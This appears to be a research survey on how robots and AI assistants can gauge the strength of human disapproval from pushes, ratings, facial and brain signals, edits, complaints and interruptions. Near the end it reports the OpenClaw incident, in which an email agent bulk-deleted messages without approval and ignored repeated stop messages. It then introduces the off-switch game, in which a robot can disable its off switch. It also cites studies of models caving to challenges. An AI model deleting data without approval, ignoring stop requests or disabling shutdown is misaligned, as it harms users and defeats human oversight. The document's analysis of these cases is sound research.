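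A robot should check whether it visibly changed its behaviour after the first push before treating a second as a sign of stronger disapproval. If it did not, the second push is mostly a repeat, and the two together are little more evidence of disapproval than one. The robot should also look for a fault in its own response, such as a minimum force that the first push failed to reach. Much the same applies when someone retypes an instruction that a software agent has ignored.

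If the mug did come down by 5 centimetres and the person pushes it down again, the second push shows that the new height is still too high, so it should move the robot's estimate further. If they push it back up, the robot probably went too far. A push that changes a different feature may be part of the same adjustment as the first push, in which case the robot should score the two together. If the robot fixed the height and the person stopped pushing, but they push again when the mug is too high the following week, the later push is fairly independent evidence that they care about the height.

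"Visibly" matters because a robot may have changed its plan for the end of the path while its next few seconds of motion look the same as before. The person can't know this, so they may push again even though the first push worked.

Persistence with a robot that hasn't responded can still reveal something about strength. Suppose a push costs the person 0.5 in effort. It is worth making if

chance that the push works × difference in reward > 0.5

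Someone who thinks a push has an 80% chance of working will push if the difference is more than 0.625. If several failures lower their estimate to 20%, they will continue only if the difference is more than 2.5. A person who keeps pushing after losing hope in the robot therefore probably disapproves strongly. But many of Oviatt and colleagues' participants thought speaking more clearly would work, and people who stay hopeful may persist over something minor.

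Giving up is even harder to interpret. After the second failure, more of the children in Parreira and colleagues' experiment stopped talking to the robot and looked around for the researcher. They still wanted the researcher to come back, but no longer expected the robot to help.

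## Continuous ratings, facial reactions and brain signals

People may still grimace at a robot after they stop expecting it to respond, and those who never touch it may be willing to rate it. A learner can use such signals to find out what someone thinks of behaviour they let continue. The signals can be deliberate, such as ratings, or involuntary, such as the brain's response to a mistake.

### Rating an agent while it acts

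In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches a software agent and presses keys to reward or punish it. As *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes, the agent learns to predict what rating each action would get by reducing the error

rating given − rating predicted

It then picks the action with the highest predicted rating.

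People need time to see an action, judge it and press a key, and by then the agent has moved on. TAMER therefore divides the credit for each press among the agent's recent actions, in proportion to how likely it is that the person was reacting to each one. *Deep TAMER* (2017), a neural-network version, compares two assumptions about the delay. The first treats every delay between 0.28 and 4 seconds as equally likely, so the last second before the press gets 19% of the credit. The second is a curve that peaks at about 0.28 seconds, so the last second gets 87%. Under the first assumption, a punishment for a mug that has just tipped over would count mostly against moments when it was still upright. Even so, after seven minutes of training by key press, agents playing a bowling game scored higher than the people who had trained them.

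Every key press has the same size, so TAMER can't record a mild objection. The frequency of presses doesn't convey strength either, at least in the implementation that *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) describes, because the agent learns only when the person gives feedback. Someone who punishes every high pass and someone who punishes one in ten would teach it the same rating.

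*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaces the keys with a sliding scale. The person hovers a mouse over a window on the screen, and its position gives a rating between −1 and 1 at every step. Zhang and colleagues assume that everyone takes the same time to react, and shift all ratings back by 2 seconds in a bowling game and 1 second in two maze games. They chose these figures by trying the games themselves. If someone takes 1.5 seconds to react in a maze, the system applies each rating to what happened half a second after the behaviour they were rating. People with faster reflexes tended to train better agents in the quicker of the two maze games.

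The agent adds the person's rating to the reward from the game. In the mazes it gets 10 for reaching its target and loses 1 for each step. The worst possible rating lowers the total by 1, as much as one extra step does. The designers set how much a rating counts against the game's reward, and the person cannot indicate that a mistake was as bad as ten extra steps.

While the person rates the agent, a second neural network learns to predict their ratings. After ten minutes the network takes over from the person, and the agent trains on its predictions for another ten. Zhang and colleagues tested the system with 50 people who had no training in the tasks. In bowling it did about as well as other methods. In the mazes, its agents reached a success rate up to 30% higher than agents trained without human ratings. Averaged over all 50 people, their success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher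 than that of agents trained with an improved version of Deep TAMER that used discrete ratings.

This comparison doesn't show how much the finer scale helped. Zhang and colleagues' agents also learned from the game's own reward and took future rewards into account, while the Deep TAMER agents did neither. A fairer test would be to round the same mouse positions to −1, 0 or 1 and retrain the agents.

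### Ratings that drift

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, re-examined the ratings from those 50 people and found that they often rated very similar behaviour differently at different times. Ji and Chen think that people reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the goal. If so, people rate behaviour against what they expect at that moment, and a rating of −0.5 in the first minute may not mean the same as a rating of −0.5 in the ninth.

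Their solution is to compare only ratings given within about five seconds of each other. The method treats two ratings as tied if they differ by less than 5% of the range, and otherwise records only which was higher, so on a scale from −1 to 1, differences of 0.2 and 1.5 get the same label. This discards most of the detail the sliding scale was meant to capture. Even so, agents trained this way beat the original ones in all three games when the ratings came from the 15 people who had done best on a set of cognitive tests. With everyone's ratings, they did slightly worse than the original agents in one of the mazes.

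Ji and Chen got the best results by training a separate reward model for each of 50 people and having the models vote on each pair. The agent learns from the share of votes, so a pair that splits the models 45 to 5 has more influence than one that splits them 26 to 24. But a large majority shows that people agree, which makes the preference more certain without showing how strong it is.

Graded ratings may still show which of two faults one person minds more. In *Hybrid Brain-Computer-Interfacing for Human-Compliant Robots*, Fiederer, Völker and colleagues (2019) had three people use a thumbstick to rate a robot arm as it went through the motions of bringing them a cup. Two of them gave lower average ratings when the arm stopped out of reach (−0.50 and −0.70) than when its hand was above and behind their head (−0.33 and −0.52). The third, who had the most experience with robots, gave a lower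 average rating when the hand was above and behind their head (−0.28) than when the arm stopped out of reach (−0.17). These results are only an illustration, because there were just three people and their ratings varied a lot from moment to moment. Thumbstick ratings can also drift, as the person with no experience of robots rated the arm's correct positions lower as the session went on.

### Facial and bodily reactions

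Rating a robot continuously is tiring and hard to do while cooking or carrying something. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) investigates whether a TAMER agent can learn from facial expressions instead. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), a neural network first learns to map people's reactions to facts about the task, such as the reward for what just happened or how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour. An agent then uses this mapping to learn.

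To train the network, the researchers recorded the faces of people watching an agent perform a task imperfectly. The network could then rank events in the task by reward using only the recorded faces. It also improved the agent's behaviour using live reactions, and helped evaluate a robot arm's movements in a different task. The ranking suggests that faces contain more than yes-or-no information, but it doesn't show how much worse one event was than another.

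Most later researchers who studied faces used them to detect whether a robot had made an error, not how bad the error was. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, had 23 people teach a robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta, and programmed the arm to drop one. People's faces began to change half a second after the error became obvious, and the reaction lasted 11.8 seconds on average. Everyone noticed the error, but two people showed no visible reaction. Two others reacted repeatedly to the robot's ordinary movements.

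Of the 17 facial movements the researchers measured, 16 differed significantly in intensity between reactions to the error and other moments. The exception was lowering the brow, which is part of a frown and might seem the most obvious sign of disapproval.

Their detector scores each third of a second from 0 to 1, according to how confidently it classifies the face as reacting to an error. It reports an error once the last 11 scores add up to at least 6. Six scores of 1 or eleven of 0.55 would be enough, so the total depends on both how recognisable the reaction is and how long it lasts. Everyone saw the same dropped box, so the experiment can't show whether worse errors produce stronger expressions. But people's ratings of how bad it was varied (mean 4.91 out of 7, standard deviation 1.70), so one could check whether those who rated it worse also reacted more strongly.

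Reactions are harder to interpret outside the laboratory. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, a field study of a coffee-making robot, people smiled at 60% of its errors, but in 62% of visits they also smiled when nothing was going wrong. Participants in Oviatt and colleagues' study had also smiled and laughed at a computer's mistakes, most of all at absurd ones. The coffee robot's users grimaced only at errors, but at just 21% of them, so a robot that relied on grimaces would miss most of its errors.

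The average reaction time in that field study was 18.8 seconds, compared with half a second in the laboratory, partly because the researchers started the clock at different points. In the laboratory they started it when an observer was certain that the error was happening, and in the field at the first moment when anyone could have noticed it. People in the field could also look at their phones or talk to friends.

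Some evidence suggests that reactions grow as an error's consequences unfold. The coffee robot failed to recover immediately from 22 errors, and 64% of these drew further reactions at later steps. Most were more explicit than the first. One person said "Oh no" when the robot dropped a coffee capsule, and later explained that it couldn't brew coffee without one. People may have minded more as their drink went wrong, or they may just have understood the problem better. People in groups also volunteered extra information about far more errors than people on their own did (96% compared with 15%), so counting comments would make groups seem to mind errors far more.

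Facial reactions may be more useful for deciding when to ask a question. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a robot that watches people's faces, listens to their speech and, when it suspects an error, asks whether everything is going to plan. In a study with 28 people, it detected errors faster than a robot that waited for people to report them, and people liked it better. The person's answer can correct a false alarm, and could also show how serious the error was.

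### The brain's response to a mistake

When people notice an error, electrodes on their scalp can pick up a characteristic change in voltage called an error-related potential. After a person's own mistake, the voltage dips within about 50 to 100 milliseconds and then rises. People also produce such responses, usually a little later, when they see a machine make a mistake. These responses require no movement, so a robot could in principle learn from someone who can't move.

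A robot could read strength of disapproval from this response only if the response grew with the severity of the mistake. It does seem to grow when people make errors in their own movements. In *EEG Theta Dynamics within Frontal and Parietal Cortices for Error Processing*, prisms made people miss a target they were pointing at, and the size of the miss affected two parts of the response, which peaked 75 and 186 milliseconds after they touched the screen. *Action Monitoring Cortical Activity Coupled to Submovements* reports a similar correlation with how far a cursor strayed from its path, but adds that error signals do not grow with the size of the error when people aren't moving. People watching a robot usually aren't moving.

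The most direct test with a machine that makes errors found no effect of error severity. In *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback* (Spüler and Niethammer, 2015), 10 people steered a cursor around falling blocks. Every few seconds, the cursor went off course by 45, 90 or 180 degrees for two seconds. A classifier using their brain signals could tell these errors from normal play 64–66% of the time, but could tell one angle from another only 47.1–50.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Each person experienced about 600 of these errors, so the result is not just due to a shortage of data. But a larger angle isn't always a worse mistake, since going 45 degrees off course into a block is worse than going 180 degrees off course into empty space.

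A small experiment by Iturrate and colleagues suggests the opposite. According to the review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, two people watched a virtual robot reach for one of five positions, with the middle one correct. A classifier distinguished large errors from small ones about 70% of the time for one person and 60% for the other. It distinguished left from right more accurately, at about 90% and more than 80%, so it may have detected where people were looking as well as how they judged the error.

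The response also depends on what the person expected. *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* sets out the common view that one part of the response grows with how much worse an outcome is than the person expected. If so, a loss of 3 when someone expected no loss should produce a bigger response than a loss of 10 when they expected to lose 8. *Reinforcement learning in motor skill acquisition* describes a similar pattern for success, in which people who had often hit a target showed smaller responses when they hit it again. A robot that usually fails may therefore get weaker responses to its mistakes, even when people mind them just as much.

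The review *Errare machinale est* reports that the size of the response also depends on the importance of the error and the person's awareness of having made it. So severity probably has some influence, but a robot would struggle to separate its effect from those of surprise and attention.

Brain signals are more useful for finding a person's limits. In *Inferring individual evaluation criteria for reaching trajectories with obstacle avoidance* (Iwane, Billard and Millán, 2023), 17 people watched a robot arm move past a wine glass and released a joystick if the arm came too close. A decoder (a classifier trained on brain recordings) learned to recognise the responses that accompanied a release. The researchers used its output to estimate how each person traded a short path against a safe distance from the glass. These estimates matched the person's own decoded responses 89.9% of the time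 and other people's 88.1% of the time, a small but significant difference. Like a threshold learned from interventions, the estimates show which paths a person rejects but not how strongly. The signal may also include brain activity from letting go of the joystick.

### How much weight to give a brain signal

Two 2025 experiments from Korea University used decoded brain signals to train a simulated robot arm to move objects past obstacles. The arm otherwise received rewards only for success and penalties for collisions, so it had little to learn from. In both, the decoder estimated p, the probability that a person would see the latest action as an error, and the arm received

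task reward + weight × brain reward

Kim, Shin and Lee's *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used 1 − p as the brain reward. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with brain signals, 0% without them, and 54% with a detailed, hand-designed reward. Of the three weights tested (0.1, 0.4 and 0.7), 0.7 worked best. Kim's master's thesis (2025) reports the same experiment, so it isn't independent evidence for a high weight.

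Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used 0.5 − p instead, which punishes the arm when an error is more likely than not. They got the best results with a weight of 0.3:

| Weight on brain signal | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
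| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

They suggest that a high weight amplifies noise in the signal and makes the arm too cautious. This fits the result at a weight of 0.5, where the arm had the fewest collisions and the lowest success rate. Success also fell at 0.4, but there the arm collided more often than it did without brain signals, so caution doesn't explain that drop. The results varied so much between runs that the differences between neighbouring weights may be due to chance.

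Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.4 helped in the first experiment but hurt in the second. The experiments used different formulas and training times. When p is 0.8, for example, the first formula gives the arm a reward of 0.2, while the second gives it a penalty of 0.3. The best weight also depends on the size of the task reward, so neither 0.3 nor 0.7 can be taken as the right weight for a person's disapproval in general.

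In both experiments, the researchers replayed recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier study, instead of having anyone watch the simulated arm. The results show that a noisy error signal can speed up learning, but the recordings can't show how much those people would have minded the simulated arm's mistakes.

### Certainty that an error occurred

Both experiments give a lower reward for a higher p, as if p measured how serious the error was. But the researchers trained the decoder on recordings labelled only "error" or "no error", so p estimates how likely it is that the "error" label applies. A p of 0.9 means that the recording looks very much like a response to an error, but the error may have been trivial.

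Suppose that a person's brain response averages 0 when nothing is wrong and 2 after an error, that errors happen half the time, and that the noise in each recording has a standard deviation of 1. The decoder's estimate is then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 × response − 2)))

A response of 2 gives a p of 0.88, so the formula 0.5 − p gives the robot a penalty of 0.38. If a loose electrode doubles the noise, a decoder that allows for this divides the expression 2 × response − 2 by 4. The same response then gives a p of 0.62 and a penalty of 0.12, less than a third of what it was, even though the person minds the mistake just as much.

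Even if the response did grow with severity, p would barely change once the response was large. With the good electrode, a response of 4 gives a p of 0.998 and a response of 6 gives 0.99995, so the robot would get almost the same penalty for a serious mistake as for a disastrous one.

Differences between people cause the same problem. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed 13 studies and found average accuracies from 54% to 87.2%. A well-calibrated decoder will give less extreme values of p for someone whose signals are hard to read. A robot that used these values as grades of disapproval would give less weight to that person's objections, however strong they were.

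One remedy is to train the decoder on graded ratings instead of error labels, so that it estimates the rating. Fiederer and colleagues tried this with their thumbstick ratings from three people, but brain signals alone predicted the ratings poorly. The position of the robot's hand predicted them much better, with correlations of up to 0.869.

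## Interruptions, edits and tone with language-model assistants

People edit the drafts that chatbots and software agents write, complain about their answers and interrupt them mid-task. Software records all of this as text, so it is much easier to collect than physical pushes on a robot. Developers already train language models on some of it, but mostly to learn what was wrong rather than how much the person minded.

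### Edits and edit distance

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, consider a writing assistant whose drafts people correct before using them. The cost of a draft is its edit distance from the corrected version, meaning the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. They count these in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. An untouched draft costs nothing, and the assistant tries to keep the total low over time:

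total cost = sum over drafts of distance(draft, corrected draft)

Their algorithm, CIPHER, leaves the language model itself unchanged. If the user edits a draft by more than a set amount, CIPHER prompts the model to describe a preference that would explain the edits, such as "bullet points, brief". For each new document, it looks up the descriptions from the most similar earlier documents, merges them and adds the result to the model's instructions. If the edits stay within the set amount, CIPHER treats the description it used as correct and stores it again.

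Gao and colleagues tested this on two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 played the user. It first decided whether each draft satisfied a hidden preference, then edited only the drafts that did not. The researchers added the first step because GPT-4 otherwise edited every draft, including the good ones. CIPHER had the lowest total edit cost of the methods they compared.

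Edit distance is a reasonable measure of the work a draft causes, which the researchers wanted to reduce, but a poor measure of how strongly someone disapproves. Suppose a pharmacist uses an assistant to answer patients. One draft reads "You can take these tablets with alcohol", and the pharmacist changes "can" to "cannot". The distance is 1. Another draft lists six things to bring to an appointment, separated by commas, and the pharmacist puts each on its own line after a dash. If every word, punctuation mark and line break is one token, the edit replaces five commas with line breaks and adds one more line break and six dashes, so the distance is 12. A learner that used distance as strength of disapproval would infer that the pharmacist minded the layout twelve times as much as the dangerous advice.

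With a tolerance of 1 or more, CIPHER would learn nothing from the first edit and treat the draft as a success. The experiments did not test this, because the hidden preferences were about style, such as a casual tone or the use of emojis. A language model comparing both versions could detect that the first edit reversed the meaning, but the judgment of how serious the mistake was would then come from the model instead of the pharmacist.

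A lack of edits is also ambiguous. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between coding agents and open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Developers kept 59.4% of the code that agents wrote overall, and 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer saved. The researchers point out that the agents may have done better work in those sessions, or the developers may have checked it less carefully.

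### Stated strength and margin losses

Companies also pay people to compare pairs of answers, and can ask them how much better one answer is. The standard way to learn from comparisons, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives, uses the Bradley–Terry model. This is the noisily rational model with two options and a beta of 1. If the gap is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one, the training penalty, or loss, is

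loss = ln(1 + exp(−gap))

The formula treats slight and strong preferences alike, which *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) describes as a notable limitation. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, adds a margin, m:

loss = ln(1 + exp(m − gap))

Meta's annotators rated each preference on a four-point scale, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta then trained its reward model with a loss that included a larger margin for stronger preferences. If the model scores the preferred response 1 point above the other, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 2.13 with a margin of 3, so training pushes harder to widen the gap when the stated preference is strong.

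Meta found that the margin could make its reward model for helpfulness more accurate, especially on pairs of clearly different answers. The finished model picked the same answer as the annotators in 80.7% of the helpfulness comparisons they rated "significantly better", 67.5% of those rated "better", 60.9% of those rated "slightly better" and 54.7% of the rest. The ratings therefore contain information, but some of it may be about how certain the annotators were, since the lowest rating covers both small differences and being unsure.

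The designer also chooses the margins, which strongly affect the result. Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B in 88 of 100 comparisons and give the same strength every time. Without a margin, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two answers' scores is 2. The best gap is 2.9 with a margin of 1 and 4.8 with a margin of 3, although the annotators' choices are the same. For any single comparison, the loss also keeps falling as the gap widens in favour of the preferred answer, so a "slightly better" rating never penalises the model for a gap that is too large.

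*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares the margin loss with a scaled loss, which multiplies the plain loss by the strength of the preference:

loss = m × ln(1 + exp(−gap))

For a gap of 1 and a strength of 3, the scaled loss is 0.94 and the margin loss is 2.13. According to the paper, the higher loss may push a model away from predictions that were already correct. The scaled loss penalizes serious mistakes more heavily. If the model scores the wrong answer much higher, with a gap of −3 and the same strength, the scaled loss is 9.15 and the margin loss is 6.00.

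In the example with 88 of 100 comparisons, the scaled loss leaves the best gap at 2, because multiplying every term by the same number doesn't move the minimum. Scaling the loss gives strong preferences more influence without requiring a larger difference in reward. Hu and colleagues' television recommender similarly used the amount watched as a measure of confidence.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) weights pairs of answers according to whether each answer is graded good, normal or bad. A pair with the same grade gets a weight of 1, a good answer against a normal one gets 3, and a good answer against a bad one gets 10. These weights come from an earlier system in which GPT-4o judged how much better one answer was, and the grades don't show that the proportions are right. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators at least chose the numbers themselves, by saying how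 much they would pay for each improvement.

### Complaints in chat logs

Most people who use a chatbot don't grade its answers, but they often react to them in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied these reactions in two public collections of conversations. One came from a website where people compare models, and the other from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. They sorted negative feedback into four types:

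- rephrasing the request
- pointing out a mistake without correcting it
- pointing out a mistake and explaining how to correct it
- asking for something that was missing

The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise. They also had GPT-4o mini look for feedback. It found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

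Praise turned out to be a risky signal. On the comparison website, many of the requests that led to praise were for something harmful, and people were praising the model for complying. A company that rewarded every praised answer would train its model to comply with harmful requests more often.

Liu and colleagues first trained small models to produce more answers like those that people had praised and fewer like those they had criticised. The results were mixed, and one model's score on WildBench, a set of long and complex requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3. They then had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers, using either the request alone or both the request and the complaint, and trained the small models on the rewritten answers. The table shows how one of them, Vicuna-7B, performed when trained on data from the free-access logs. MT-Bench is a set of short questions.

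| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Random answers, rewritten from the request | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten from the request | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints helped with short questions and hurt with long ones. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already specify exactly what the person wants, so a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. They conclude that feedback from logs is a noisy training signal.

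Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) disagree in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had a language model insert small errors into good answers, for example by removing a condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Other models then tried to improve the answers, with or without simulated feedback about the error. A small model fixed 42.7% of the errors without feedback and 77.9% with it, while a large model fixed 86.3% without it and 95.6% with it. With real complaints from chat logs, the rates rose from 26% to 53% and from 70% to 89%.

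They blame the way researchers usually evaluate feedback, which is to ask a language model which of two answers is better. In the real cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judging model preferred that answer 54% of the time for the small model and 34% for the large one. Such judges seem to miss the same errors that models fail to fix without help.

The evidence from inserted errors is convincing, but the evidence from real complaints is weaker. For the real complaints, a model that had read the complaint judged whether the new answer addressed it, which favours answers written to address it. Its verdicts also agreed poorly with human annotators' verdicts (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors). The two groups also tested different things, and a complaint can help a model repair the answer it refers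 to without helping the model answer other people's questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to filter the complaints, and it judged that only 47.9% would apply to everyone asking the same question. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that complaint wouldn't apply to everyone who asks for a pasta recipe.

Neither group tried to estimate how annoyed people were. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives detailed rules for turning reactions to coding agents into rewards, but labels them only positive, neutral or negative. "OK" is positive if the person goes on to use the result, and neutral if they ask for a change. An error message that appears after someone follows the agent's instructions is negative by default. A change of requirements is neutral unless the person also sounds dissatisfied. Tone can therefore change a label from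 neutral to negative, but the labels don't record how dissatisfied the person is.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which uses recorded sessions to simulate users of coding agents, tells its judging model to consider what the person wrote and what the agent had just done rather than rely on tone alone. This is sensible for deciding whether someone objected, since a blunt message may just be the next instruction. But the model gives furious and mild corrections the same label.

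It may be difficult to do much better from transcripts. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for cases of developers pushing back in 20,574 coding sessions. A second check rejected almost half of the 29,896 cases it found. In some of the rejected cases, the model had flagged behaviour that the developer had not objected to. The researchers then classified the remaining cases in six ways, including by how much damage the agent had done. Two human experts agreed on the severity of the damage in 71% of a sample, and the language model matched their final labels in only 64%, its worst result of the six. Damage should be easier to judge from a transcript than disapproval.

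Logs also leave out a lot of dissatisfaction. Tang and colleagues could not see when developers silently rejected an agent's work or fixed the code themselves. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of 16 people, users whose conversations had gone wrong often repeated themselves with little effort or gave up. Inexperienced users were especially likely to give up, and some of them did not know they could give feedback. Someone who leaves after one bad answer may be more dissatisfied than someone who stays and complains three times.

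### Mild and harsh wording

A language model might respond to harsh wording even without being trained on complaints. Most experiments on this vary the tone of a question and measure how often the model answers correctly. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to GPT-4o. The model got 80.8% right when the wording was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude, a difference of about two questions.

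Later results suggest that there is no general rule:

- *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and found that most differences between tones were not statistically significant.
- *Mind Your Tone* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, reports 76.47% accuracy for the rudest of its eight levels and 75.82% for the politest. One of Google's models did best with a threatening tone.
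- Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, collected 22,500 pairs of prompts and responses in three languages. The effect of politeness depended on the language and the model, and was largest for Llama.

These experiments concern requests, whereas a correction comes after an answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which asking "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. People can therefore get a model to change its answer without expressing strong feeling. The same paper examines SycEval, which challenges models with four increasingly strong rebuttals. SycEval changes the timing of the challenge as well as its strength, so it is harder to tell what effect strength has by itself.

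When a person challenges a model's answer, the alternative they offer seems to matter more than how firmly they disagree. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the statement that the model is wrong from the alternative answer that usually comes with it. For short factual questions, the alternative answer had almost all of the effect. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) adds that a model's response to a challenge depends on how much space it has to reason. When the reply was too short for the model to finish reasoning, giving in to a wrong challenge and correcting a real mistake looked like one tendency to change the answer. With enough space, the two could be told apart, and correcting mistakes became the larger effect.

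Strong emotion can still change how a model replies. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) describes models that received repeated negative feedback while working on impossible puzzles. In one version, 77% of replies scored 5 or more on a scale of expressed frustration by the eighth turn. The scores rose much less when the model could not see its earlier failures. The paper also reports that models respond more to negative emotion than to neutral criticism. But a reply that sounds more distressed isn't necessarily a better correction, so this doesn't show that the model has inferred how much the problem matters to the person.

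A more direct test would give the model the same correction in mild and harsh wording, at the same point in the same task, and measure how much the model changes its work. It could also vary how serious the mistake was, to check whether the model responds to the anger or to the mistake.

### How often people interrupt coding agents

Many coding agents let people stop them partway through a task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people do this with Claude Code, the company's own agent. People who had used it for around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

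Experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. New users let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from checking each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

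Letting an agent approve its own actions could raise the number of interruptions without changing how often people disapprove. Suppose two developers each object to 9 turns in every 100. The first reviews each action before it runs, refuses four of the nine and interrupts the agent over the other five. The second lets the agent approve its own actions and interrupts all nine. A learner that counted only interruptions would infer that the second developer was almost twice as dissatisfied.

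Many interruptions also don't express disapproval. In a sample of 500,000, the commonest reasons were:

- to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%)
- the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%)
- the person had enough help to continue alone (7%)
- the person wanted to do the next step themselves (7%)
- the person had changed their requirements (5%)

The last three reasons make up 19% of interruptions and needn't involve any fault in the agent's work. Even the first includes cases where the agent only lacked information. The percentages are approximate because Claude assigned the reasons and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying conversations, to protect privacy.

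People also usually object without interrupting. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back in 45.7%, usually by waiting for the agent to finish and then asking for a correction or reporting a failure. The rates were similar whether the agent had written nearly all of the code or none of it. These developers chose to publish their logs, so they may not be typical.

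A survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), found that developers mainly intervene when an agent misreads what they meant, does more or less than they asked, or goes in a direction they didn't want. Developers also said when agents should check with them first, including before changes to critical or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%). The first answer suggests that people care about the stakes, while the second is about uncertainty. How much freedom developers gave their agents varied much more from person to person than between kinds of work, so a learner would need to compare each person's interruptions with their own habits, as it would with pushes.

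Fewer interruptions can mean that an agent has improved. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But frequency is weak evidence of how bad any one mistake was. A developer who interrupts once to save a production database may disapprove more strongly than a developer who interrupts ten times over variable names.

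### Stop messages that did not stop an agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software compacted its record of the conversation and lost her instruction in the process. The agent then began deleting emails in bulk.

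Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, transcribed the screenshot that Yue posted. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on and whether the agent could describe what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands throughout, including one with a comment about looping "until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on to shut it down.

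Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. It replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The reply is not good evidence of what happened inside the agent, since Yue's explanation was that the agent had lost the instruction.

The messages became shorter and more forceful, and finally switched to capital letters. This probably reflects growing alarm, but the agent was deleting more emails every minute and had not responded to the earlier messages, so the later ones are partly repeats of the same objection. A learner that processed each message separately could also have missed the start of the objection. The rules in *SWE-WhatIf* don't count a request for an explanation as pushing back, so the 6:00 message would probably not have affected the agent's reward.

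PC Gamer (2026) reports that OpenClaw would apparently have stopped if Yue had sent the word "stop" by itself. She never did. Her messages used more words and emphasis, so they did not match the command. The failure therefore had little to do with judging how upset she was. A test version from OpenClaw (2026), numbered for the following day, added "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that" to the recognised phrases. It also allowed punctuation at the end, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!".

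The new version still requires the stop phrase to be the whole message. This prevents a request such as "stop using bullet points" from halting the agent, but someone who explains why they want the agent to stop may also be less likely to stop it than someone who sends a single word.

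## How a system should act on a graded refusal

When someone objects to what a system is doing, the system has to decide whether to stop now and how much to change its behaviour later. To stop, as the agent deleting Summer Yue's emails should have done, it only needs to know that the person wants it to, but knowing how much they minded helps it decide whether to do something similar next week.

### The off-switch game

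*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the decision to stop. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. Its goal is to do what is best for the person, but U is unknown to it. It can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch first. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

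| Robot's move | Person switches it off | Person allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

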